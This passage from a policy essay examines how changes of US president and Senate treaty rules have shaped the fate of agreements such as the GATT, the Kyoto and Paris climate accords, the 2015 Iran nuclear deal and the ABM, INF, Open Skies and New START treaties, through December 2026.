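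Some of the other rules conflicted with American law. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman* (1947) sets out the solution, which was for governments to apply those rules provisionally and only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Any government could leave on 60 days' notice. An earlier draft had provided for an interim trade committee, but Senator Eugene Millikin, a leading protectionist, attacked it as an attempt to set up a provisional ITO without Congress. The negotiators replaced the committee with meetings of the members.

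The GATT was a much weaker commitment on paper than the ITO charter, but it outlasted six changes of party in the White House before the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. It did not require Congress to change any laws, and its benefits began almost at once. Its original members had accounted for about three quarters of world trade before the war, so a president who gave the required 60 days' notice of withdrawal would have put many American exporters at risk of higher tariffs.

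Congress tolerated the GATT without endorsing it. When it renewed the president's authority to negotiate tariffs in 1951, it added that the renewal implied neither approval nor disapproval of the agreement. It also kept some control, because presidents had to ask Congress for new authority each time it expired.

In 1950 the GATT still had no permanent secretariat, and a member that lost a dispute could ignore the result. The GATT probably contributed to the ITO's failure, since abandoning the ITO charter meant losing less once the tariff cuts were in force. In *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950), the State Department told American diplomats to explain that other organisations had made parts of the charter unnecessary.

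### The Kyoto Protocol

On 25 July 1997, before negotiators had finished writing a climate treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit developed countries' emissions without also scheduling limits for developing countries in the same period. The resolution did not bind the president, but it showed him how the Senate was likely to vote.

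The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set emissions limits only for developed countries. Bill Clinton's administration signed it in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, two months after taking office. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Chuck Hagel defended that decision in the Senate by citing its 1997 vote against signing such an agreement and the protocol's exemption of 134 countries, including China and India.

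The Kyoto Protocol had no visible route to 67 Senate votes under Clinton, and Al Gore would have faced the same problem if he had won the 2000 election. Bush's rejection of the protocol was therefore not simply an effect of turnover, although it followed a change of party and made clear to other governments that they should stop waiting for the US to ratify. The change of president mattered more in 2017, when Trump abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Obama had signed.

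The 95–0 vote probably overstates how much senators disliked the idea of a climate treaty. A senator who wanted a strong one could support the resolution to help American negotiators press China and India for commitments. If that was the plan, it failed, and the administration signed anyway. Putnam observes that negotiators who knew exactly what their legislature would approve would never submit an agreement it would reject. Clinton had unusually good information about the Senate's position and never submitted the agreement. Calling this "involuntary" is generous, because he had good reason to think he could not keep the promise he signed. In the 2015 Paris Agreement negotiations, Obama's officials sought a form that would not need the Senate's consent.

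### Warnings before each signature

Foreign governments had clear warnings about Versailles and Kyoto. In March 1919, more than three months before Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles, Lodge read out a statement by 37 Republican senators and senators-elect who opposed the League in its proposed form. Thirty-three votes were enough to block a treaty. The Senate's 95–0 vote came more than fifteen months before the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol.

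The ITO's prospects in Congress were harder to judge. When the Havana conference ended, Republicans controlled Congress and Millikin chaired the Senate Finance Committee, but eight months later the Democrats won both chambers. In May 1949 the British trade minister told his colleagues in a Board of Trade paper, *The Havana Charter for an International Trade Organisation*, that informed opinion held the odds were fairly strongly in favour of Congress accepting the charter. The forecast was wrong, although Britain had been Washington's closest partner in the project from the start.

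Britain had prepared for a possible American refusal by making its own acceptance of the International Trade Organization (ITO) charter conditional on American acceptance. The minister proposed to put a resolution before Parliament about a month later, before Congress voted, but to hold the debate only once Britain knew that the United States would accept the charter. If Congress refused, Britain would have lost nothing, and Congress would bear the "full onus" of killing the ITO. Britain meanwhile had the GATT's tariff cuts.

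This caution protects each country but can keep the agreement from taking effect. By the end of October 1949, only Australia and Liberia had ratified the International Trade Organization's charter, according to *International Trade Organization* (1950), and Australia's ratification was conditional on Britain and the United States also ratifying. Britain abandoned the charter in February 1951, soon after Truman did. Most signatories of the Kyoto Protocol went ahead without the United States, and it took effect in 2005, but it did not limit the emissions of the United States, then the largest emitter.

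## Agreements made on the president's authority

In 2015 Barack Obama concluded two agreements that most Republicans in Congress opposed, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the nuclear deal with Iran. He sent neither to the Senate as a treaty. Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats, so even with every Democrat in favour, he would have needed 21 Republican votes to reach the two thirds required to approve a treaty.

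President Obama would not have come close to the 67 Senate votes needed to approve the Iran deal as a treaty. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against the deal, which suggests that a treaty would have won about 42 votes, 25 too few. The Senate never held a comparable vote on the Paris Agreement. Its main complaint about the Kyoto Protocol, that large developing countries had no obligations, did not apply to Paris, but nobody in the administration seems to have thought that 67 senators would support the agreement.

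Bypassing the Senate allowed both agreements to take effect while Obama was in office, the Iran deal in January 2016 and the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. But it also allowed a successor who opposed them to withdraw without anyone's permission.

The legal case for bypassing the Senate differed between the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement. The administration treated the Iran deal as a political commitment, not a treaty that needed Senate approval. Paris is harder to classify because it mixes binding and nonbinding parts. Governments must submit an emissions target every five years and report on their progress, but they choose the target themselves and have no legal duty to meet it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) quotes the law professor Michael Gerrard as saying that Obama saw no need for a Senate vote because the agreement imposed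 no binding obligations on the United States. That is a little too simple, given the binding procedures. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions makes a better argument, that Paris elaborates a climate treaty the Senate approved in 1992.

### In and out of Paris

The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice.

| Step | Formal act | Took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First entry (Obama) | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
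| First exit (Trump) | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Second entry (Biden) | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Second exit (Trump) | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

The long gaps between announcement and exit result from Article 28 of the Paris Agreement. A country cannot give notice until three years after the agreement took effect for it, and must then wait another year, as the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d* (2025), the official notice of the second US exit, sets out. Trump announced the first exit in June 2017 but could not give notice until November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, the day after he lost the presidential election, and lasted only 107 days.

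The Paris Agreement's three-year bar on withdrawal constrained Trump in 2017 because Obama had joined at the end of his presidency. Joe Biden rejoined on his first day, so the bar expired in February 2024, eleven months before Trump returned to office, leaving only the one-year notice period. To constrain a successor with the bar, a president would have to join late in a term, when other governments have the most reason to doubt that the United States will keep its promise.

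These rules kept the United States formally in the agreement for about 97% of the period from November 2016 to January 2026, even though a president who rejected it held office for more than half of that time.

### Leaving the climate convention

Trump's second administration also decided to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. No other country has ever left the convention. George H. W. Bush took the United States into it in 1992 with the Senate's consent, by 92 votes to 0 according to Carbon Brief.

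The decision came in a memorandum of 7 January 2026 that covered 66 international bodies. Its wording left some doubt about what Trump had ordered, because it defined withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation or funding. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith pointed out on the legal site Just Security that this was not quite the same as a formal exit. The formal notice followed on 27 February 2026 and, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7* (2026), takes effect on 27 February 2027. In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the UN climate convention, though no longer to the Paris Agreement.

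Only parties to the UN climate convention can be in the Paris Agreement, so after February 2027 a president who wanted to return to the agreement would have to rejoin both. The convention takes effect for a new member after 90 days, and the agreement after another 30. A president who took office on 20 January 2029 and acted at once could be back in the agreement around 20 May, if the Senate did not have to vote again.

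Lawyers disagree about that condition. Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent did not expire when Trump withdrew, so a later president can rely on it. Oona Hathaway of Yale told Carbon Brief there is a "very strong case" for this and cited the International Labour Organization, which the Ford administration left and the Carter administration rejoined without asking Congress. The precedent is useful but inexact, because the United States had originally joined it through a vote of both chambers, not an Article II treaty.

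Scientific American reports that some legal experts hold the opposing view, that the Senate's consent covers joining a treaty only once and that rejoining after a president withdraws requires new consent. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks there is now "no way back" into the climate treaties because the Senate would have to approve them again.

Galbraith's argument seems stronger. If one president could withdraw from a treaty alone but the next needed 67 Senate votes to rejoin, a single letter could cancel a decision that the president and the Senate had made together. But her view would leave the Senate little say after its first vote, since presidents could then leave and rejoin the same treaty indefinitely. Harold Koh, a former State Department lawyer, would avoid both results by denying that presidents can withdraw from such agreements on their own,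 according to *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations*.

No court has ruled on rejoining a treaty. In Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*, Gerrard suggests that judges who treat leaving as a political question might treat rejoining the same way. That would favour whichever president acted first and left opponents to sue. A foreign government would still not know whether the next Republican president would regard the return as valid or give notice of withdrawal again.

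### Membership and emissions policy

Membership of the Paris Agreement is a poor guide to what the United States did about emissions. The Supreme Court suspended Obama's main rule for power stations, the Clean Power Plan, in February 2016, before he joined the agreement, and the rule never operated. Trump's officials repealed it in 2019, while the United States was still a party. By then, power companies had cut their emissions by about as much as the plan required for 2030, largely because gas and renewables had become cheaper than coal.

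Biden set a new target of cutting emissions to 50–52% below their 2005 level by 2030. The target had support from legislation as well as regulation, because Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, with large tax credits for clean energy. In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut short many of the credits for wind and solar power. That month, the Environmental Protection Agency also proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for many federal limits on them. The United States was still in the Paris Agreement when Congress and the agency took these steps.

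The statute lasted longer than an executive order would have, but after the presidency and both chambers of Congress changed hands, its opponents undid parts of it through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

US payments to the Green Climate Fund, which supports projects in developing countries, have changed with each president. Obama pledged $3 billion and paid $1 billion before Trump stopped the payments. Biden paid another $1 billion and pledged a further $3 billion, but Trump then cancelled the $4 billion outstanding. The fund received a third of the $6 billion promised under the two Democratic presidents.

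Trump had already stopped honoring much of the US commitment before he gave notice to leave the convention. In 2025 the United States failed to report its emissions as required, stopped paying its share of the secretariat's budget (usually about 22%) and sent no delegation to the annual summit. Paul Watkinson, a veteran French negotiator, told Carbon Brief that formal departure would not change what the United States was likely to do. He is probably right about this administration. The exit matters more for the next one, which could have resumed reporting and payments without any legal dispute if the United States had stayed in the convention.

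### What Iran gave up and what it got

In the Iran deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China lifted or suspended sanctions.

The central limit was on enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Iran agreed to stay at or below 3.67% for 15 years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kilograms of uranium). It also removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

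Iran had to meet many of its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal before it received the promised sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The American commitments consisted largely of sanctions waivers that the president had to renew every few months, so a successor could end the relief by not renewing them. Iran kept its dismantled centrifuges in storage, so it could reinstall them if the United States withdrew, as it did in 2018.

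On 9 March 2015, four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton warned Iran's leaders about this weakness in an open letter. They wrote that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda and replied that international law would not let the United States abandon the deal so easily. The next president did abandon it, as Cotton had warned. The senators were also trying to stop the deal by making the American promise less credible, although Obama's

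choice of an executive agreement had already shown Iran that a successor could revoke it.

Congress had a limited vote on the Iran nuclear deal. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Obama signed in May 2015, barred him from waiving sanctions set by Congress while it reviewed the deal, and allowed it to pass a resolution of disapproval. Obama could veto the resolution, so opponents would have needed two thirds of both chambers to stop him, whereas a treaty would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate. He did not have to use his veto, because 42 Democrats used the filibuster to block a final vote on the resolution.

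The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act allowed the 2015 nuclear deal to take effect but gave it little protection. It required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was still in the national interest. Trump certified twice in 2017 and refused in October. Refusing to certify did not end the agreement, and the United States stayed in it for another seven months.

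### The exit of 2018

On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and ordered that US sanctions be restored. IAEA inspectors had reported since January 2016 that Iran was within the deal's main limits, except that it twice slightly exceeded the heavy-water limit in 2016 and corrected this each time. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association writes in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that Trump left "despite Iran's compliance" and that the renewed sanctions ended nearly all the trade and investment the deal had permitted. European governments stayed in the deal but could not persuade their companies to risk losing access to the American market.

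Iran had stated in the agreement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments. It waited about a year before doing so.

| Period | Iran's highest level of enrichment |
| --- | --- |
| Before the interim agreement of November 2013 | About 20% |
| January 2016 to mid-2019, under the deal | Up to 3.67% |
| July 2019 | About 4.5% |
| January 2021 | 20% |
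| April 2021 onwards | 60% |

By the time Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% and another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The total was about 45 times what the deal allowed.

### A guarantee that Biden could not give

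Biden had promised to return to the Iran nuclear deal, and indirect talks began in Vienna in April 2021. That June, Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, a hardliner, to replace the president who had agreed to the deal. Raisi's negotiators wanted a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again under a later president.

American officials answered that no president could legally bind a successor. Biden could promise only his own conduct, and in October 2021 he joined European leaders in stating that the United States would stay in full compliance as long as Iran did.

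A treaty would have given Iran a stronger legal claim but not the guarantee it wanted, because presidents also withdraw from treaties. A statute repealing the sanctions would have protected Iran better, but Biden had no prospect of getting one through Congress. After a repeal, restoring the sanctions would have required another act of Congress or a new use of the president's emergency powers.

Iran had an economic reason to demand a guarantee that the deal would outlast Biden's term. A foreign company that signed an oil contract in 2022 could rely on Biden's waivers only until January 2025, and few oil projects pay for themselves in three years. The companies knew this, so Iran could expect to receive less from the second deal than from the first, even if Biden fully complied. The two sides also disagreed about the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation,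 and about an IAEA investigation into traces of undeclared uranium. The talks failed in the autumn of 2022.

### Snapback

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a much stronger safeguard against Iranian cheating than against an American exit. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal that July, lifted earlier UN sanctions but included a way to restore them, known as snapback. Russia or China could ordinarily have vetoed new sanctions. Under snapback, the Council would vote instead on whether to keep the relief, so any permanent member could restore the sanctions with its veto.

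1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council that another participant is seriously failing to perform its commitments.
2. Within ten days, the Council's president must put forward a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief.
3. The Council has 30 days from the notification to pass it. Any permanent member can veto it, including the one that complained.
4. If the resolution fails and the complaint still stands, the old sanctions return automatically.

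Trump's exit from the deal left the United States unable to use this mechanism. In 2020 his administration tried to trigger it to stop a UN arms embargo on Iran from expiring. The Council's president refused to proceed, on the ground that a country that had left was no longer a participant.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, before the resolution and its snapback clause were due to expire on 18 October. They offered to extend the deadline by six months if Iran resumed talks and dealt with the most urgent concerns about its nuclear programme, which it had closed to inspectors after the June attacks. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the notification unlawful and said it bypassed the deal's dispute procedure.

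On 19 September the Council voted on the resolution to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, nine members voted against it and two abstained, according to the United Nations, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions returned when the 30 days ended on 27 September, as did an older UN demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Davenport had expected little economic effect because American sanctions had already caused most of the economic damage, and she doubted that Russia and China would enforce the UN measures.

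Snapback restored the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections, as its designers intended. But it could punish Iran only by ending what was left of the agreement, and it gave Iran no remedy when the United States stopped meeting its own commitments.

### War and the search for another deal

The conflict has since escalated from sanctions to war. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran agreed in September to a procedure for readmitting inspectors but declared it void in November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second, larger war. The most intense fighting wound down in April.

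In June 2026 Washington and Tehran reached an interim agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The 2015 agreement had the same weakness but lasted longer. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after the 2026 agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. He asked what use an agreement would be if it were broken within two months. The United States now wants written guarantees that Iran will give up its stockpile and never resume enrichment.

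The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not verify where the uranium was or what condition it was in. On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*, although Qatar was still passing messages. Three days later a senior Iranian official repeated that the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil exports, would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, including lifting American sanctions, according to Shafaq News' *Iran's Rezaei rejects concessions on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

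### Whether the Iran deal was worth keeping

Trump and other critics would object that the deal was a bad one, so leaving it is weak evidence of how the United States treats good ones. They had reasonable complaints. The limits on centrifuges would have begun to lapse after ten years, and the cap on enrichment after 15. The deal did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and the money from sanctions relief could help pay for both. A president who thinks a predecessor's agreement is dangerous should not have to keep it just because it is already in place.

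But the expiry dates make a stronger case for negotiating an extension than for leaving in 2018. If the deal had lasted, Iran would have to keep uranium enrichment at or below 3.67% until January 2031. Instead, it reached 60% within three years of the American exit. Trump expected sanctions to force Iran into a better agreement, but eight years later the two countries have not reached one. *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, mentions press reports that mediators wanted to bring back the 3.67% limit, though Iran denied discussing it.

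The US exit was not solely to blame for Iran's nuclear expansion. In April 2021, while Biden was trying to return to the deal, Iran chose to enrich uranium to 60%, far beyond any civilian need it could point to. Supporters of Trump's policy argue that he left office before the pressure could work and that Biden enforced the sanctions too loosely. Nobody can show that Iran would have kept to the deal's limits for another decade, but it had kept to them for more than three years, including a year in which it received little of what it had been promised.

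The quality of the deal matters less to a foreign partner than to an American voter. The partner needs to know whether the next president will want to keep the agreement, and in this case 47 senators had warned in advance that the next president could revoke it.

### Why only one could be restored

President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement with one signature and a 30-day wait, but he failed to restore the Iran nuclear deal in about a year and a half of talks. The agreements' legal forms do not explain the difference, because the Iran deal was nonbinding and, if anything, should have been easier to rejoin.

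How the other side had responded mattered more. The remaining parties to the Paris Agreement kept it running without the United States. Each had set its own target, and none had made its participation conditional on US membership, so they had nothing to renegotiate when Biden rejoined. Iran had limited its nuclear programme only in exchange for sanctions relief. When the relief stopped, it built better centrifuges and learned to enrich uranium to higher levels, and no later agreement could undo that knowledge. Its new government also asked for more than the previous one had accepted.

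Returning was also easy because the Paris Agreement required little of governments beyond what they had chosen for themselves. As a result, neither Trump's withdrawal nor Biden's return made much difference to what other countries could count on from the United States. Developing countries that had been relying on the Green Climate Fund, however, were in a position more like Iran's, since rejoining did not make up for the years of missing payments.

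## Withdrawal from ratified arms control treaties

Between 2002 and 2026, the United States ceased to be a party to four arms control treaties that the Senate had approved and to which Russia belonged. President Obama's successor also withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, which never had the Senate's consent and might have lasted longer as a treaty.

| Treaty | What it did | Senate vote | End for the United States |
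| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Restricted defences against long-range missiles | 88–2 | Withdrawal, June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 93–5 | Withdrawal, August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another | Two thirds, no recorded tally | Withdrawal, November 2020 |
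| New START, 2010 | Capped deployed long-range nuclear weapons | 71–26 | Expiry, February 2026 |

A large Senate majority did not make a treaty safer from withdrawal. Presidents withdrew from two treaties that almost every senator had supported, while the treaty with the narrowest recorded vote stayed in force until its term ended.

### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that missile defences make a nuclear arms race worse, because each side builds more missiles to overwhelm the other's interceptors. It allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and from 1974 only one site. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* explains. The departing government had to describe those events,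 but nobody could reject its description.

Bill Clinton had tried to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, eleven months after taking office. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) argued that the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and rogue states. He did not accuse Russia of breaking it, and he repeated a pledge to cut the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads.

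Russia's first response was mild. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, because Russian missiles could get through any missile defence. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But three weeks earlier the two presidents had signed another treaty, which limited each side to Bush's range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads.

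The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty may have done more harm years later than it did at first. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as a response to the withdrawal, though Russia might have built them anyway. By 2026 American officials were complaining that New START did not cover all of them.

No later administration tried to restore the ABM Treaty. Construction of an interceptor site in Alaska began two days after the United States withdrew. In 2010, Barack Obama needed Republican votes for New START, so he accepted the loss of the ABM Treaty and assured senators that the new treaty would not limit American missile defences.

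### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles too. American officials said that Russia had begun to deploy the missile by 2017.

Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in February 2019, under a clause much like the ABM Treaty's. He cited Russia's violation of the treaty, and had also complained that China was free to build the missiles it banned. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and the United States tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days later. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region until the United States did, but dropped this pledge in August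 2025.

Joe Biden didn't try to revive the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty itself. In January 2022 his administration offered to discuss limits on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, but Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. In 2024 Biden announced plans to station American intermediate-range missiles in Germany.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty was meant to reduce the fear of surprise attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), members had flown about 1,500 observation flights by October 2019, and the United States flew nearly three times as many over Russia as Russia flew over the United States. Many European members had no observation satellites of their own, so they gained more from the flights than the United States did.

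On 22 May 2020, Trump gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty. His officials cited Russian restrictions on observation flights, including a 500 km limit on flight distance over Kaliningrad and a ban on flying within 10 km of Russia's border with two breakaway regions of Georgia.

Congress had tried to protect the Open Skies Treaty with a December 2019 defence law that required the administration to tell Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. Trump signed the law but called that provision constitutionally doubtful, and then ignored it. *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* (Rademaker, 2021) recounts that the Justice Department backed him in September 2020. If Trump had informed Congress on 22 May 2020 and waited 120 days before giving notice, the withdrawal would have taken effect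 around 19 March 2021, and Biden would have had two months in office to cancel it.

As a candidate, Biden had condemned the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, so a return seemed possible. Russia began its own withdrawal in January 2021 but hinted that it might stop if the United States rejoined. *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister as adding, "But nobody should expect Russia to make any concessions." The United States wanted Russia to lift its restrictions first.

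On 27 May 2021 the Biden administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin the Open Skies Treaty and blamed Russia's failure to return to compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Will Not Rejoin Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The Air Force was already retiring the two aircraft it had used for the treaty flights. Russia left the treaty that December.

### The extension of New START

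New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but its text let the two governments extend it once, by up to five years. The United States could do this without another Senate vote.

Trump's first administration did not extend New START. It wanted China to join the talks, and in late 2020 it discussed a one-year extension with Russia, but the two sides could not agree on how to verify an accompanying freeze on warheads. Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and completed a full five-year extension on 3 February, two days before the treaty was due to expire.

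Electoral turnover saved New START. A re-elected Trump might have accepted a shorter extension, but he had shown no interest in a simple five-year one. The timing was also lucky. If the treaty had expired three weeks earlier, before Biden took office, he would have had nothing to extend, and a replacement would have needed 67 votes in a Senate where his party held 50 seats.

After Biden saved New START, much of it soon stopped operating. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over Western support for Ukraine but promised to respect the caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the State Department could not rule out small breaches in 2024 but judged "with high confidence"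 that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's caps for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It could not be extended again because it allowed only one extension, but Trump could still have kept the caps as a political commitment.

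### Limits since February 2026

New START's expiration has left American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still obliges both countries to negotiate on disarmament, but it sets no numerical limits.

An informal limit may have existed for a time after the expiry. Just before it, negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed observing the caps for six more months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but the White House press secretary, asked whether there was a temporary agreement, said "Not to my knowledge" (The War Zone, 2026). Russia's foreign minister told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

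By August the two governments were not holding talks on the subject, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

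Russia's conditional promise is therefore the closest thing to a numerical limit in December 2026, and its condition may no longer hold. The US Navy began loading more missiles onto some submarines within days of the expiry, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). Kommersant reported that the Air Force has also said it is ready to put extra warheads on its 400 Minuteman III missiles, which carry one each. Without inspections or data exchanges, neither country can easily check whether the other has exceeded the old caps.

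### Turnover and its rivals

Republican presidents who had replaced Democrats made all three withdrawals, but Richard Nixon, Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, who had signed the treaties, were also Republicans. Republican opinion on arms control had changed, so a foreign government could not have judged how likely a treaty was to last from the party of the president who signed it.

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted through three changes of party in the White House before a president withdrew after the fourth. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, which was not a ratified treaty, after the first such change. This is some evidence that ratified treaties last longer, but the Senate's consent may not be the cause. A treaty that can win 67 Senate votes has support in both parties from the start, and the ABM and INF treaties also suited Moscow for many years.

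Russian violations explain the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty fairly well, but they don't explain the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of building a radar that violated the ABM Treaty, and Moscow eventually admitted it, but the United States stayed in. George W. Bush later withdrew without accusing Russia of a violation. Obama stayed in the INF Treaty for more than two years after accusing Russia of violating it, and Trump then withdrew. Their situations were not quite the same, because Russia was still testing the missile for most of those two years and had it in service under Trump, so a Democrat might also have withdrawn by 2019.

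New technology mattered most for the ABM Treaty. Better interceptors and the prospect of North Korean missiles made the treaty's limits a greater disadvantage for the United States. But Clinton dealt with much the same technology, and in 2000 he put off deciding whether to deploy missile defenses and left the treaty in place. Satellites had made Open Skies less useful to the United States, but most analysts already believed this when it signed the treaty, so satellites cannot explain why it left 28 years later.

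China had no bearing on the US withdrawal from Open Skies and little on the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, but it is a more plausible reason for the end of New START. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China may have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, and a United States that wants to deter China and Russia at once could need more than the 1,550 deployed warheads the treaty allowed. But Russia and the United States each have roughly 4,000 warheads in total, and China refuses to negotiate until they make further cuts. Biden also knew that China's arsenal was growing when he extended the treaty.

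Violations and new weapons gave every president reasons to withdraw from treaties, and a change of party seems to have sometimes brought in one who was ready to act on them.

### One-way exit

A president can withdraw from a treaty acting alone, but a successor who wants to return needs the other country's agreement and usually the votes of 67 senators. If one political party tends to leave treaties and the other cannot restore them, the number of treaties will fall as the parties alternate in office, even when most presidents favour them.

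Suppose the sceptical party leaves each treaty with probability *r* during its time in office, and the friendly party restores each lost treaty with probability *q* during its own. If they keep alternating, the share of treaties in force at the end of a friendly presidency settles at

*q* / (1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*))

If *r* is 0.5 and the friendly party always succeeds in restoring treaties, all of them are back in force by the time it leaves office. If it succeeds half the time, 67% are in force at that point, and if it succeeds one time in ten, only 18% are. If it never succeeds, the sceptical party withdraws from half the remaining treaties each time it governs, until none are left.

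The formula leaves out new treaties, which can replace lost ones. New START was such a treaty, and 13 Republican senators voted for it in 2010. The United States and Russia have not concluded another nuclear arms treaty since.

Lawyers disagree about whether a president can rejoin the Open Skies Treaty without a new Senate vote, as they do about the climate convention. Galbraith (2021) argued in *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty* that the Senate's 1993 consent was still valid. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, objects that a president could then use the Senate's 1955 vote to revive the defence treaty with Taiwan and commit the country to a possible war with China.

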